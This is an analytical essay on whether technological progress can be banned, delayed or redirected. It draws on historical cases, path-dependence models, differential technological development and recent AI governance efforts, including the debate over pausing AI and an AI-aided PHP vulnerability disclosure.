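In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory announced such a pause, and several had trained more powerful systems within two years.

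Berg and his colleagues asked for a similar pause in 1974 and got it, but they were asking a small profession to postpone experiments that had not yet led to a commercial product. By 2023 AI companies had customers, investors and rivals, and any one of them could have lost its position by pausing for six months.

In October 2025 the same institute organised a statement that had a narrower target but demanded more. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and strong public support for it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Like the warning about mirror life, the statement tried to prevent something that nobody had yet built, but several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build superintelligence.

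Voluntary promises have weakened as well. Anthropic, a leading AI company, promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its systems' abilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The organisers of a statement criticising the company cited this decision, as The Next Web reported in November 2026 in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO". The decision could be an honest response to the situation, since a company that pauses alone may achieve little if its competitors carry on. But a company that simply wanted to stay ahead would make the same decision. In either case, the episode shows that a promise is fragile when its maker can withdraw it.

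Governments have so far discussed oversight more than a halt. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in "We need to draw a line in the sand" that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British law, Business Quarter reported in December 2026 in "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation". None of the compact's four aims would itself stop or pause development, but independent checks on what companies are doing would make a later pause easier to enforce.

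AI also faces grassroots opposition. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* describes the AI Resist List, a public database of lawsuits, worker organising, community campaigns and artistic protests. The list is based on the premise that the industry's talk of inevitability can be challenged. It documents that many people are trying to resist, but not how much development they have prevented. For example, a campaign that moves a data centre to another town has not slowed AI down.

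AI meets one of Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban fairly well, because training the most advanced systems takes enormous data centres and scarce chips. It clearly fails the other two, since demand is huge and no single authority can decide for everyone. The equipment is visible, but AI Impacts points out that inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI system from one that is updating a search engine, whereas they would soon recognise an unauthorised nuclear plant. Maas adds that earlier technologies were easier to give up when they took many years to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, whereas AI earns money at each stage.

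### What the cases support

The table sorts the main cases by whether the technology worked and how strongly people wanted it when the restraint began. The outcomes differ too much to summarize as a count of successes and failures.

| Technology | Did it work? | Demand | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather weapons | Hardly | Strong, then weak | Known hostile use ended in 1972 |
| Blinding lasers | Probably | Weak | Ban in place since the 1990s |
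| Biological weapons | Yes | Strong in some states | Partial restraint, with a huge secret breach |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Strong | Few owners, but large arsenals |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Strong among scientists | Delay of about seven months |
| Human cloning | Probably | Very weak | No credible case since 1997 |
| Heritable genome editing | Yes | Limited, growing | One known breach, in 2018 |
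| Mirror bacteria | Not yet | Weak | Too early to judge |
| Advanced AI | Yes | Very strong | No general pause |

The evidence is strongest that restraint can delay a technology. Researchers who wanted to use recombinant DNA still paused their experiments, and safety rules were ready when they resumed. There is also good evidence that restraint can limit how widely a technology is adopted, even when it works and governments want it, since far fewer states have nuclear or biological weapons than could have built them. Lasting abandonment is much rarer, and the clear examples are mostly technologies that performed badly, had a good substitute or attracted few buyers.

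The cases in the table are enough to reject the strict claim that technological progress is unstoppable, because decisions clearly changed who developed some useful technologies and when. But they aren't enough to reject Bostrom's weaker 2002 claim about technologies that have great commercial potential and need no rare materials or large factories, because none of the cases is a lasting and complete halt to a technology of that kind.

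Successful restraint is probably more common than the lists suggest. Maas observes that people remember dangerous weapons that appeared and treaties that failed, but pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. Governments may also keep plans for such weapons secret. Historians can mistake restraint for technical failure if they assume that a state gave up on a weapon only because it would never have worked.

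Secrecy also hides failures. Someone surveying arms control in 1985 could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, even though thousands of Soviet scientists were already working on biological weapons. Some of today's apparent successes may turn out to be failures once more archives open or more people defect.

Easy cases also receive more weight than they deserve because the technology would probably have been given up anyway. Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that armies had a 90% chance of giving up weather weapons if treaties have no effect and a 95% chance if treaties work. Someone who began with even odds on whether treaties work should raise that probability only to 51% on learning that armies gave the weapons up. For an effective weapon that armies badly wanted, the chances might be 20% and 80%, and the same observation would raise the probability to 80%. A hundred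 technologies that hardly anyone wanted could therefore be weaker evidence than a few countries that could build a nuclear bomb, wanted one and stopped.

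## Whether technological progress follows one line

The history of bans can't settle whether technological progress follows one line, because even a long ban may only delay a step that every path includes. People who say it does follow one line may mean that technologies have to arrive in a fixed order, that each purpose has one best design that everyone ends up using, or that every society that keeps developing reaches the same final set of capabilities.

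Differential technological development (DTD) assumes that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. If the order were fixed, nobody could bring a vaccine platform forward relative to an engineered pathogen. Supporters of DTD may overestimate how much of the order can change, but it is unfair to accuse them of believing that it is fixed.

Some of the order in which technologies appear is fixed. Engineers couldn't have built a nuclear reactor before physicists discovered fission. But prerequisites usually leave several orders possible. Suppose that, of four technologies, the first must come before the second and the third before the fourth. Six of the 24 possible orders meet both conditions. The order has also differed between places. In the Near East and Europe, people worked bronze for well over a thousand years before iron became common, while in much of sub-Saharan Africa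 smiths smelted iron without an earlier bronze age.

The criticism has more force against the beliefs in one best design and one end state. Bostrom's completion conjecture is a version of the second belief, since he expects people to obtain all important basic capabilities if research continues. Cremer and Kemp object that the techno-utopian approach allows only two outcomes for humanity, technological maturity or existential catastrophe. Neither the conjecture nor DTD requires a single best design, but much of the writing on DTD treats the possible technologies and their dangers as fixed, so that people can change only when each technology arrives.

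The earlier model of the gap has this fault. In its first example, designing the dangerous technology to have a yearly hazard of 0.01 instead of 0.04 would cut the chance of catastrophe from 18.1% to 4.9% without any change in timing. Sandbrink and colleagues allow for this, because safety and substitute technologies are both ways of choosing a different design. How much such a choice can achieve depends on whether a safer design can beat competing designs and stay in use.

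### How an early lead can decide the outcome

Economists call it path dependence when early choices or accidents decide which of several possible technologies prevails. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, introduces the idea with an imaginary island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to use. At first people drive on both sides. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it for safety, and a small reward wouldn't persuade any driver to switch. Even an economist who knew every driver's preferences couldn't have predicted which side would win.

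Arthur then builds a model in which two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, partly because makers learn from experience and improve the product, and partly because users gain from having the same thing as other users. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it.

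Two equally common types of user arrive one at a time in random order. Each user chooses whichever technology is better for them at that moment and keeps it. The table shows the payoffs with arbitrary numbers, where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of people who have already adopted technologies A and B.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer A | 10 + 0.1·n(A) | 8 + 0.1·n(B) |
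| Users who prefer B | 8 + 0.1·n(A) | 10 + 0.1·n(B) |

At first, each type follows its own preference, and the lead moves back and forth like the score in a coin-tossing game. A user who prefers A chooses B if 8 + 0.1·n(B) is greater than 10 + 0.1·n(A), which happens when B leads by more than 20 adopters. From then on everyone chooses B, so its lead can only grow. The same is true of A. With these numbers, one technology wins after about 440 adopters on average, and each is equally likely to win.

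A small early subsidy can greatly change the odds. If a government pays the first ten users to choose A, it has to offer at most slightly more than 2 to each user who prefers B, and A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 74%. Once B leads by 100, getting new users to choose A would require paying more than 8 to each one who prefers A and more than 12 to each one who prefers B. Arthur concludes that support works best early, when the outcome is still open. In the abstract of his journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he says that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily change the path later.

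The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose all users are alike, and each gets a payoff of 10 from B plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of B, or 8 from A plus 0.2 for every earlier adopter of A. The first user chooses B, and so does everyone after that. After a hundred adopters, B gives 20, but A would have given 28 if they had all chosen it. Nobody made a mistake, since no single user could have gained by going first with A.

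These results depend on the model's assumptions that users can't wait and that nobody owns either technology. An owner who expected A to become much better could sell it cheaply at first and recover the loss later, as many companies do. Arthur also says that two technologies can share the market if the gains from experience level off, or if a technology becomes costlier as it spreads. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out.

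The model is also limited when applied to catastrophic risk, because it describes which technology most people use. Even if most people adopt B, people will still know how to make A. This matters little for coal, which does its harm through wide use, but it matters a great deal for a technology like Bostrom's self-replicating robots, which could do harm even if few people made them.

### The keyboard, the steam car and the reactor

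The typewriter keyboard is the standard example of path dependence. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that the bars of his machine jammed, so he rearranged the letters into the QWERTY layout, in which the bars for most words came up from different directions. Remington produced about a thousand of the machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and most rival layouts disappeared. August Dvorak's 1932 layout was reportedly 35% faster but never caught on.

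The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). The best-known evidence for Dvorak's layout was a US Navy study from the Second World War. They found that the study made poor comparisons between its groups of typists and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 government study, ten typists who switched to his layout needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved more slowly than a group that had stayed with QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have accused the man who ran that study of bias, but later research on typing speed mostly puts the layout's advantage at only a few per cent.

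Liebowitz and Margolis make a good case that adopting QWERTY was not a serious mistake. If the alternative is barely faster, typists have little reason to retrain. But the keyboard is still evidence against one best design, because several layouts were about equally good and one became standard through historical accident. French typists mostly use another layout, AZERTY, and manage well. The keyboard example doesn't show whether an accident can decide between designs when a great deal depends on the choice.

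The early car is a more important case with weaker evidence. Steam, electric and petrol cars competed in the 1890s. Arthur thinks that petrol gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. He cites a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. But this was a calculation for a possible engine, and drivers noticed faults in early steam cars, such as how long they took to start.

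Nuclear reactors are the closest of these examples to the concerns of DTD. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, came to dominate largely because the US Navy chose them for submarines. American companies therefore had more experience with that type than with any other when they began selling power stations. Supporters of some gas-cooled designs argue that they would be easier to keep safe if the cooling failed. No rival design received comparable investment, so nobody can confidently say how good it would have become. Path dependence is hard to prove for this reason, since the best evidence would come from technologies that nobody developed.

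### Who judges which design is best

A single best design also requires agreement about what the technology is for. Pinch and Bijker (1984) examine this through the history of the bicycle in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. The usual machine of the 1870s, the Ordinary, had pedals attached to a very large front wheel. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists bicycle producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling among the groups that judged it differently. The height and speed that attracted athletic young men made the machine unsafe for many others. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretative flexibility, meaning that groups can disagree about what an object is and whether it works.

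John Dunlop's air-filled tyre shows how such a disagreement can end. According to UMSL's lecture notes *The Social Construction*, Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists didn't care about vibration, and few people liked the tyre, which was ugly and difficult to engineer. Then it turned out to be faster, and that won over important groups. Pinch and Bijker use the word closure for when groups stop arguing about a design. Rosen reports in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* that reaching closure took nineteen years for the modern bicycle, with its low wheels, rear chain drive, diamond frame and air tyres.

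The bicycle's history is good evidence that people's purposes guided its design, but weaker evidence that the design could have turned out very different. Air tyres are faster on ordinary roads whatever anyone thinks of them, and the diamond frame is light and stiff. Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, has also disputed some of the facts in Pinch and Bijker's account. A later episode supports their case better. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the record for distance cycled in one hour on a recumbent, a bicycle that the rider pedals lying back. The international cycling federation excluded such machines from its races the following year, which left manufacturers with much less reason to develop them.

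Cremer and Kemp rely on a different case, the replacement of water mills by steam engines. They write that steam was at first less reliable and efficient than water, and that factory owners chose it because they could put the engines in towns, where many people were desperate for work. They take this from the historian Andreas Malm, who sets out the evidence for the British cotton industry in *The Origins of Fossil Capital* (2013).

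In 1784, James Watt patented a steam engine that could turn machinery. In 1800, British cotton mills had 84 engines from his company and about a thousand water wheels. Steam overtook water only between the mid-1820s and the late 1830s. Malm argues that a shortage of water can't explain the switch. In 1838, mills on eleven large rivers in the English textile districts were using between 0.8% (on the Dove) and 7.2% (on the Spodden) of the available power. Water was also cheaper. By one estimate, one horsepower in 1840 cost £59 from water and £86 from steam.

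The drawback of water power was that the best falls were in the countryside, where an owner had to build a village and bring in workers from the towns. If those workers went on strike, the owner couldn't easily replace them. In 1824 Parliament repealed the laws against trade unions, and strikes spread. The engineer Robert Thom built a system of reservoirs and channels at Greenock that offered water power at about a seventh of the cost of steam in Glasgow. Seven years after it opened, about thirty of its waterfalls were still unrented. Thom wrote that manufacturers preferred Glasgow because it had a trained population ready for factory work.

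Some historians think this makes water look better than it was. *Intermittency, Location and Energy Transitions*, a geographer's critique of Malm's later book, argues that he wrongly dismisses the claims that water power was unreliable, hard to expand and tied to one place. The American evidence partly fits this objection. *Gaining Steam*, an NBER research summary, says that steam made it cheaper to expand production and supplied power all year. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, also re-examines the view that water and wind remained competitive with steam well into the nineteenth century.

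Even if Malm is right about the costs, steam had the advantage that mills could run in towns, so its adoption doesn't show that factory owners chose the worse machine for their purposes. Steam was best for the owners under the labour laws of the time, but a government that had paid for rural housing, or workers who owned the mills, might have chosen differently. The case is therefore an objection to the belief in one best design. Cremer and Kemp present it as an exception to the theory that competition selects technologies, but it isn't one, because competition with each other was one of the main pressures that drove manufacturers to the towns. Their better example is glass and steam engines, which they say people used for ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use.

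*Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly early investments in water power held back the switch to steam in the United States. It uses about 80,000 observations from census records of flour and lumber mills from 1850 to 1880. New mills were four times as likely to use steam as existing water mills were. Switching to steam cost a mill roughly two months' revenue, and about 90% of that cost came from dams and other water works that the owner couldn't resell.

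This resistance continued even as the old mills closed. Only 2% of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850, but many small new mills also started with water because it was cheaper to install, then became reluctant to switch as they grew. Hornbeck and colleagues call this recurring lock-in. In their simulations, a new technology that was cheap to install spread quickly despite the same switching costs. So a safer substitute for a dangerous technology would probably spread faster if small newcomers could afford it.

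Steam eventually won, so this is a case of delay. Someone who believes in one best design can accept all these measurements and say that its adoption was merely delayed. The distinction between delaying a technology and preventing it matters less for DTD, since a delay of several decades may be long enough to develop a defence.

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to try to explain why the same technology can look chosen at one time and unstoppable at another. He meant that a large system becomes harder to steer as it matures. People can shape a young system fairly easily, but later factories, trained engineers, suppliers, customers and laws all depend on it. One of his cases was the German chemical industry, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia by combining gases under high pressure. The industry then needed new work for its engineers and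 plants, so it went on to make methanol, and synthetic petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete, and in 1933 the Nazi government agreed to guarantee its price to the firm that made it.

Hughes's account fits Arthur's advice to act early, and it has the same weakness. People usually know least about a technology's dangers when it is easiest to change. Momentum also partly explains why determinism appeals to people. Someone who looks only at mature systems, such as today's road network, sees them when individual decisions have the least effect.

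### What separate societies had in common

The best evidence for the single-line claim comes from societies that developed without contact. People independently invented farming in several regions, including the Near East, China, New Guinea, Mesoamerica and the Andes, and writing in at least Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. The Aztecs and the Spanish, whom Barnett and colleagues compared, belonged to populations separated for more than ten thousand years. Parallels between isolated societies are stronger evidence than simultaneous invention within Europe, where inventors often read the same books and bought the same instruments.

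Societies that developed separately were most alike in their broad capabilities, but they often achieved them by different means. The Inca ran a large empire with records kept on knotted cords, roads built for walkers and llamas instead of wheeled vehicles, and suspension bridges woven from grass. The archaeologist Heather Lechtman found that Andean metalworkers cared especially about colour, and developed ways to give copper alloys a surface of gold or silver. Smiths in Europe and Asia put far more of their effort into hard tools and weapons. Both groups could smelt and alloy metal, but they developed different skills because they wanted different things from it.

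Convergence is therefore much better evidence for something like Bostrom's conjecture about capabilities than for the existence of one best design. Even for the conjecture, the evidence is limited, because farming and writing are among the things most useful to any large population, and so are where one would most expect independent invention. Chinese alchemists had discovered gunpowder by about the ninth century, and as far as historians can tell, everybody else learned of it from China, directly or indirectly. Others might have discovered it eventually, but it spread so widely within a few centuries that we can't know whether they would have.

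Modern industry began in one region and spread from there, so nobody has been able to observe whether a separate civilisation would choose to develop antibiotics, nuclear reactors or computers. Anyone who says that a rerun of the last three centuries would produce the same inventions is extrapolating from much older techniques, and critics who expect a very different result have no better evidence.

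### One level of technology or several

A good deal of economics represents technology with a single number. In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, a common version of which is

Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α),

In one model of economic growth, output depends on the stock of machines and buildings, the number of workers, and the level of technology, which grows at a steady rate that nobody in the model chooses. In later models, such as Paul Romer's of 1990, technology grows because people do research, so a government can speed it up by paying for more research. Both kinds of model treat technology as a single quantity that can only rise faster or slower, so nobody in them can choose between kinds of technology.

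Economists can use these models without believing that technology is one thing. Treating technology as a single number, A, is a reasonable simplification for explaining why incomes grow. It is misleading in discussions of risk, because A could rise by the same amount whether researchers spent a year developing only vaccines or only weapons.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find the same habit in long-term predictions about AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects technology as a whole to grow exponentially, as each new technology takes over when an older one levels off. His critic Theodore Modis expects growth to slow and level off in an S-shaped curve. Fisher and Severini object that both men fit one curve to many different processes. They cite Modis's forecast that internet use would level off at around 72% of the population. In the United States it has since passed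 90%.

But Fisher and Severini then use an aggregate of their own, comparing the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold other work back. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, progresses steadily if the two keep pace, and accelerates if innovations grow faster. This comparison helps explain what optimists and sceptics disagree about, but the three futures differ only in speed, so it doesn't show whether defences will arrive before the dangers they are meant to counter.

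Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, argues in *Direction, Distribution and Diversity!* (2010) that public debate in general treats innovation as a race along a single track. He says governments ask how fast it is going and who is ahead, but neglect to ask which way it is going, who benefits and who decides. A country that wants to cut carbon emissions, for instance, could invest mainly in reactors, in capturing carbon from coal plants, or in wind and solar power with better grids. It can't fully pursue all of these, and momentum will make the early choice harder to reverse.

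DTD answers part of Stirling's complaint, because its supporters distinguish between technologies. A funder who follows their advice chooses a direction by asking which research makes a catastrophe less likely. But supporters have said less about who should decide, and a list of dangerous and protective technologies can hide the kind of disagreement over a technology's purpose that Pinch and Bijker found even with the bicycle. Stirling shows that societies have several directions to choose from, but his argument is also incomplete, because one society's choice offers little safety if another can take the dangerous direction alone.

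Economists also model the direction of research. One of the best-known models is in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous. Firms in the model produce goods with a clean input and a dirty one, and scientists choose to improve whichever they expect to be more profitable. Expected profit rises with the input's price, the size of its market and how advanced its technology already is, because each improvement builds on earlier ones. If the dirty technology starts far enough ahead and the two inputs can replace each other, scientists keep improving the dirty one until pollution causes a disaster.

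A government can prevent this with a carbon tax and a subsidy for clean research. If the clean input is a good enough substitute, these policies can be temporary, because scientists will work on clean technology for profit once it has caught up. If the clean input is a poorer substitute, the policies have to be permanent. If producers need both inputs together, the government can avoid the disaster only by ending long-run growth.

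A simplified example with arbitrary numbers shows why waiting is costly. Suppose the dirty technology has a productivity of 100 and the clean one 50, research raises either by 10% a year, and scientists work on whichever is ahead. A government would have to pay them to work on the clean technology for eight years before it took the lead. If the government started ten years later, the dirty technology would have reached 259, and the payments would have to last eighteen years.

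There is some evidence that inventors respond to incentives and tend to continue earlier lines of research, as they do in the model. In a 2016 study of car patents, Aghion, Hémous and three other economists found that companies facing higher fuel prices, including taxes, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies that had worked on dirty engines also tended to continue with them.

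The model applies much better to substitute technologies than to defences. A cleaner fuel takes customers from a dirty one, and its sales can eventually pay for the research behind it. A vaccine against an engineered pathogen takes no customers from whoever might build the pathogen, and it may have no market before an attack. Support for such a defence may have to be permanent, even if it succeeds.

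Solar power is probably the clearest case of a government-supported substitute that later became competitive. Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954, and one of its first important uses was on satellites, where cost mattered little. Solar panels cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, in today's money, and less than 40 cents by 2019. Their price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total capacity ever installed, a rate at which ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, reduce the price by 89%.

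Much of the early demand for solar panels came from government policy. The United States and Japan funded research after the 1973 oil crisis, Japan subsidised solar roofs in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity. Chinese manufacturers then greatly expanded production, at first largely for customers in Europe. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies that enlarged the market accounted for around 60% of the fall in panel costs from 1980 to 2012.

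The result wasn't obvious beforehand. In 1983 Arthur named solar energy subsidies as an example of how hard it is to know what a technology will eventually return. He also warned that exploring many unknown paths has its own costs. Governments have backed many energy technologies that stayed expensive, so a fair test of such support would have to count those too. Capacity and price also affect each other, because people install more panels when panels get cheaper. In addition, solar manufacturers borrowed techniques and equipment from the computer chip industry.

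For several decades, how soon solar power became cheap depended on decisions in a few countries. Someone who believes that technology follows one line could reply that it was always going to become cheap, and nobody can rule this out, but DTD requires only that governments can change the date. The case is less encouraging about whether substitutes are enough on their own to displace harmful technologies. The world burned a record amount of coal in 2024, even though solar panels were cheaper than ever.

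## What re-ordering requires compared with a ban

Governments made solar power cheap sooner by funding it, and none needed another country's permission. Holding back a dangerous technology is harder, because a single country or laboratory that refuses to cooperate can undo the effort. Cremer and Kemp ask why precisely speeding up some technologies and slowing down others across the whole world should be more feasible than an outright ban. They add that the technologies are interlinked, so adjusting their timing would presumably require finely tuned regulations.

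Critics are right that delaying a technology, which is half of the proposal, takes the same enforcement as a ban for as long as the delay lasts. A government that wants a ten-year delay has to find and stop violators for ten years. But speeding up a protective technology takes money and skilled people, and usually nobody else's consent. It doesn't have to be precise either. If a funder hopes to get a vaccine platform three years early and gets it one year early, the gap between the threat and the protection against it is still a year shorter.

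| | Speed up protection | Delay the danger | Ban the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight needed | What will protect, and against what | What is dangerous, and when protection will be ready | What is dangerous, now and later |
| Separability | The work mustn't bring the danger forward as much | The rule mustn't slow protection as much | The rule mustn't stop protection or too much useful work |
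| Enforcement | Little, but people have to adopt the protection | As strict as a ban, for a limited time | Strict, with no end date |
| Main cost | Research and production | Policing, and benefits that come late | Policing, and benefits that never come |
| Who can act alone | Almost any funder | Whoever controls a bottleneck | A state, but only within its borders |
| Harm the measure can do | Wasted money, or a danger brought closer | Years of lost benefits | Lasting loss of benefits, intrusive policing |

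A ban has an advantage over a temporary delay. Companies that expect a moratorium to end have a reason to keep their teams together and prepare, so they may move very fast once it ends. A ban without an end date gives investors and students a reason to choose another field. But people who want a technology will agree more readily to wait for it than to give it up, as biologists agreed to wait with recombinant DNA.

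### Foresight and the Collingridge dilemma

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can reliably predict, years or decades ahead, which future technologies will be riskier. This is a good objection, but it applies to bans too, since lawmakers have to know what to forbid.

The best-known version of the problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in 1980. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that he saw a conflict between knowing about a risk and being able to control it. Early in a technology's life, people know too little about its harms to justify or design effective controls. By the time the harms are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

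Manufacturers adopted CFCs for refrigerators around 1930 because older coolants, such as ammonia, were poisonous. Scientists did not work out until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and by then industries worldwide used them. Nobody in 1930 could have made a reasonable case for banning them. A supporter of DTD would probably have wanted to speed up their development because they seemed safer than the older coolants.

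The dilemma is less serious for some protective technologies than for others. Clean indoor air helps against diseases that nobody has foreseen, so its supporters need little foresight. A vaccine against a particular engineered pathogen requires as much foresight as a ban on making that pathogen. A funder who backs a useless defence usually wastes only money, whereas a mistaken ban deprives people of a technology and may also prevent the research that would show it to be safe.

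Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct when they learn more. By that standard, a moratorium with regular reviews is better than a ban, and most protective research is better than either. But the advice is little use for a technology whose first accident could leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) acknowledges that differential technological development (DTD) depends on foresight. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He says DTD makes sense only if the balls have textures that give some clue to their colour before they are drawn.

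It is sometimes fairly clear which research to discourage. Using lasers to enrich uranium, for example, could make bomb material cheaper and the plants smaller and easier to hide. Bostrom would discourage this research because he thinks slightly cheaper nuclear energy could hardly make up for that danger. He also warns against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate. Nielsen points out that others count geoengineering among the protective technologies, because it might limit the damage from climate change. Both views can be right about different forms of geoengineering, so a funder or lawmaker would need to be quite specific about which forms they mean.

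### Von Neumann's lions and lambs

Even a danger that everybody foresees may depend on the same science as the defence against it. The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on American nuclear weapons, thought this was true of technology in general. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), he argued that technologies had come to affect such large areas that the Earth was running out of room to absorb the resulting tensions.

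*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quotes von Neumann's argument that technologies and their underlying sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would stop a harmful technology. He also said that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence, he cited attempts to separate secret military science from open science, which he thought succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. He expected any separation of useful from harmful subjects to disappear within about ten years.

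Von Neumann also thought that the most useful techniques tend to be the most destabilising, in a passage quoted in LawSnap's *Can We Survive Technology*. According to the extract in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he saw no safeguard except a long series of small, correct decisions, made day to day or year to year.

If von Neumann was right, his argument counts against any selective policy, including a ban on one technology, but it counts more against a permanent ban than against DTD. A permanent ban has to keep the useful and the harmful apart forever, while DTD has to do so only until the protection is ready. In the earlier example with a five-year gap, delaying the danger by five years would be enough. Clancy similarly notes that von Neumann seems to have thought several years of separation feasible, and that several years could be quite valuable if AI is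 about to transform society.

The history of nuclear weapons partly confirms von Neumann's estimate. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists persuaded colleagues in the United States to hold back papers on nuclear fission to avoid helping Germany. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, correctly guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. With much help from spies, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

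Controls on materials have lasted far longer than secrecy. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the 3–5% that most reactors use or to the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer, so civilian and military knowledge are thoroughly entangled. But inspectors can measure the enrichment, and an enrichment plant is hard to hide. More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Von Neumann was about right on how long people can keep such knowledge apart, but too pessimistic about capabilities that depend on scarce materials.

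Entanglement also varies a lot between defences. An attacker learns nothing about viruses from an air filter, but may learn a good deal from research on a vaccine against engineered pathogens, especially if scientists make the pathogens to test it. The problem is worse in AI. Nielsen has argued that some alignment work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence, and AI companies often say they need to build better systems to learn how to align them. A funder can sometimes avoid entanglement by choosing a different defence, such as filters instead of experiments on pathogens, but there may be no such alternative for superintelligence.

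### A software flaw that AI made usable

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, became public in October 2026 and show how quickly the same work can produce both a defence and an attack. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the flaws had existed for decades and could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. According to the security company Wiz, exploiting them took a chain of steps near the limit of what human researchers could do, and the most advanced AI models made this much easier.

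Researchers needed a working attack to prove that the flaws mattered. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Wiz used AI to study the flaws, refine the attack and test the repairs. Anyone with similar models could have studied the flaws and refined the attack without testing the repairs.

The researchers tried to get the order right by not disclosing the flaws in PHP until the repairs were ready. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the firm Calif had built attacks by early August, and OpenAI and Wiz later found the flaws independently. PHP's developers published the repairs on 21 October, about nine hours after the internet company Cloudflare switched on filters for its customers.

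But someone else already knew about the flaws. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* says that decoy servers at Amazon recorded attempted attacks four days before the announcement. The researchers' head start had lasted about ten weeks, compared with von Neumann's five years. Attempts rose into the millions soon after the announcement, and the US cybersecurity agency added both flaws to its list of exploited flaws. OffSeq (2026), a service that tracks security threats, reports that some attacks compromised real systems.

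The repairs also protected nobody until website owners installed them. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer had active support. In the model of the gap, protection should therefore count as arriving when people use it, which may be years after its invention.

A ban on using AI to look for software flaws would have done little good in this case, because the flaws were already there and criminals would have been the least likely to obey. Delaying everyone else's access to the strongest models so that defenders get them first is more promising, though it helps only while attackers have nothing equally good. Software is also an easy case, because anyone can copy a repair at almost no cost. Vaccinating the world takes factories, staff and months of work even after somebody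 has designed the vaccine.

### How likely to succeed a ban has to be

The model of the gap gives a rough way to compare a ban with a research programme. In the earlier example with a five-year gap, the chance of catastrophe is 18.1% if nobody does anything and 7.7% if protection comes three years sooner. Suppose that the programme is certain to achieve this, and that a failed ban leaves the gap unchanged. If the ban has a chance p of lasting success, the remaining risk is

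(1 − p) × 18.1%.

This equals 7.7% when p is about 58%. A ban that is less likely than that to last is worse than the programme.

Entanglement changes the answer considerably. If the push for protection also brings the danger forward by a year and a half, half as much as it brings protection forward, the gap falls only to three and a half years. The chance of catastrophe is then 13.1%, and a ban needs only a 28% chance of lasting success to match the programme. If the danger moves forward by the full three years, the programme achieves nothing, and a ban with even a slight chance of success is better. The table shows results under some other assumptions, all with arbitrary numbers.

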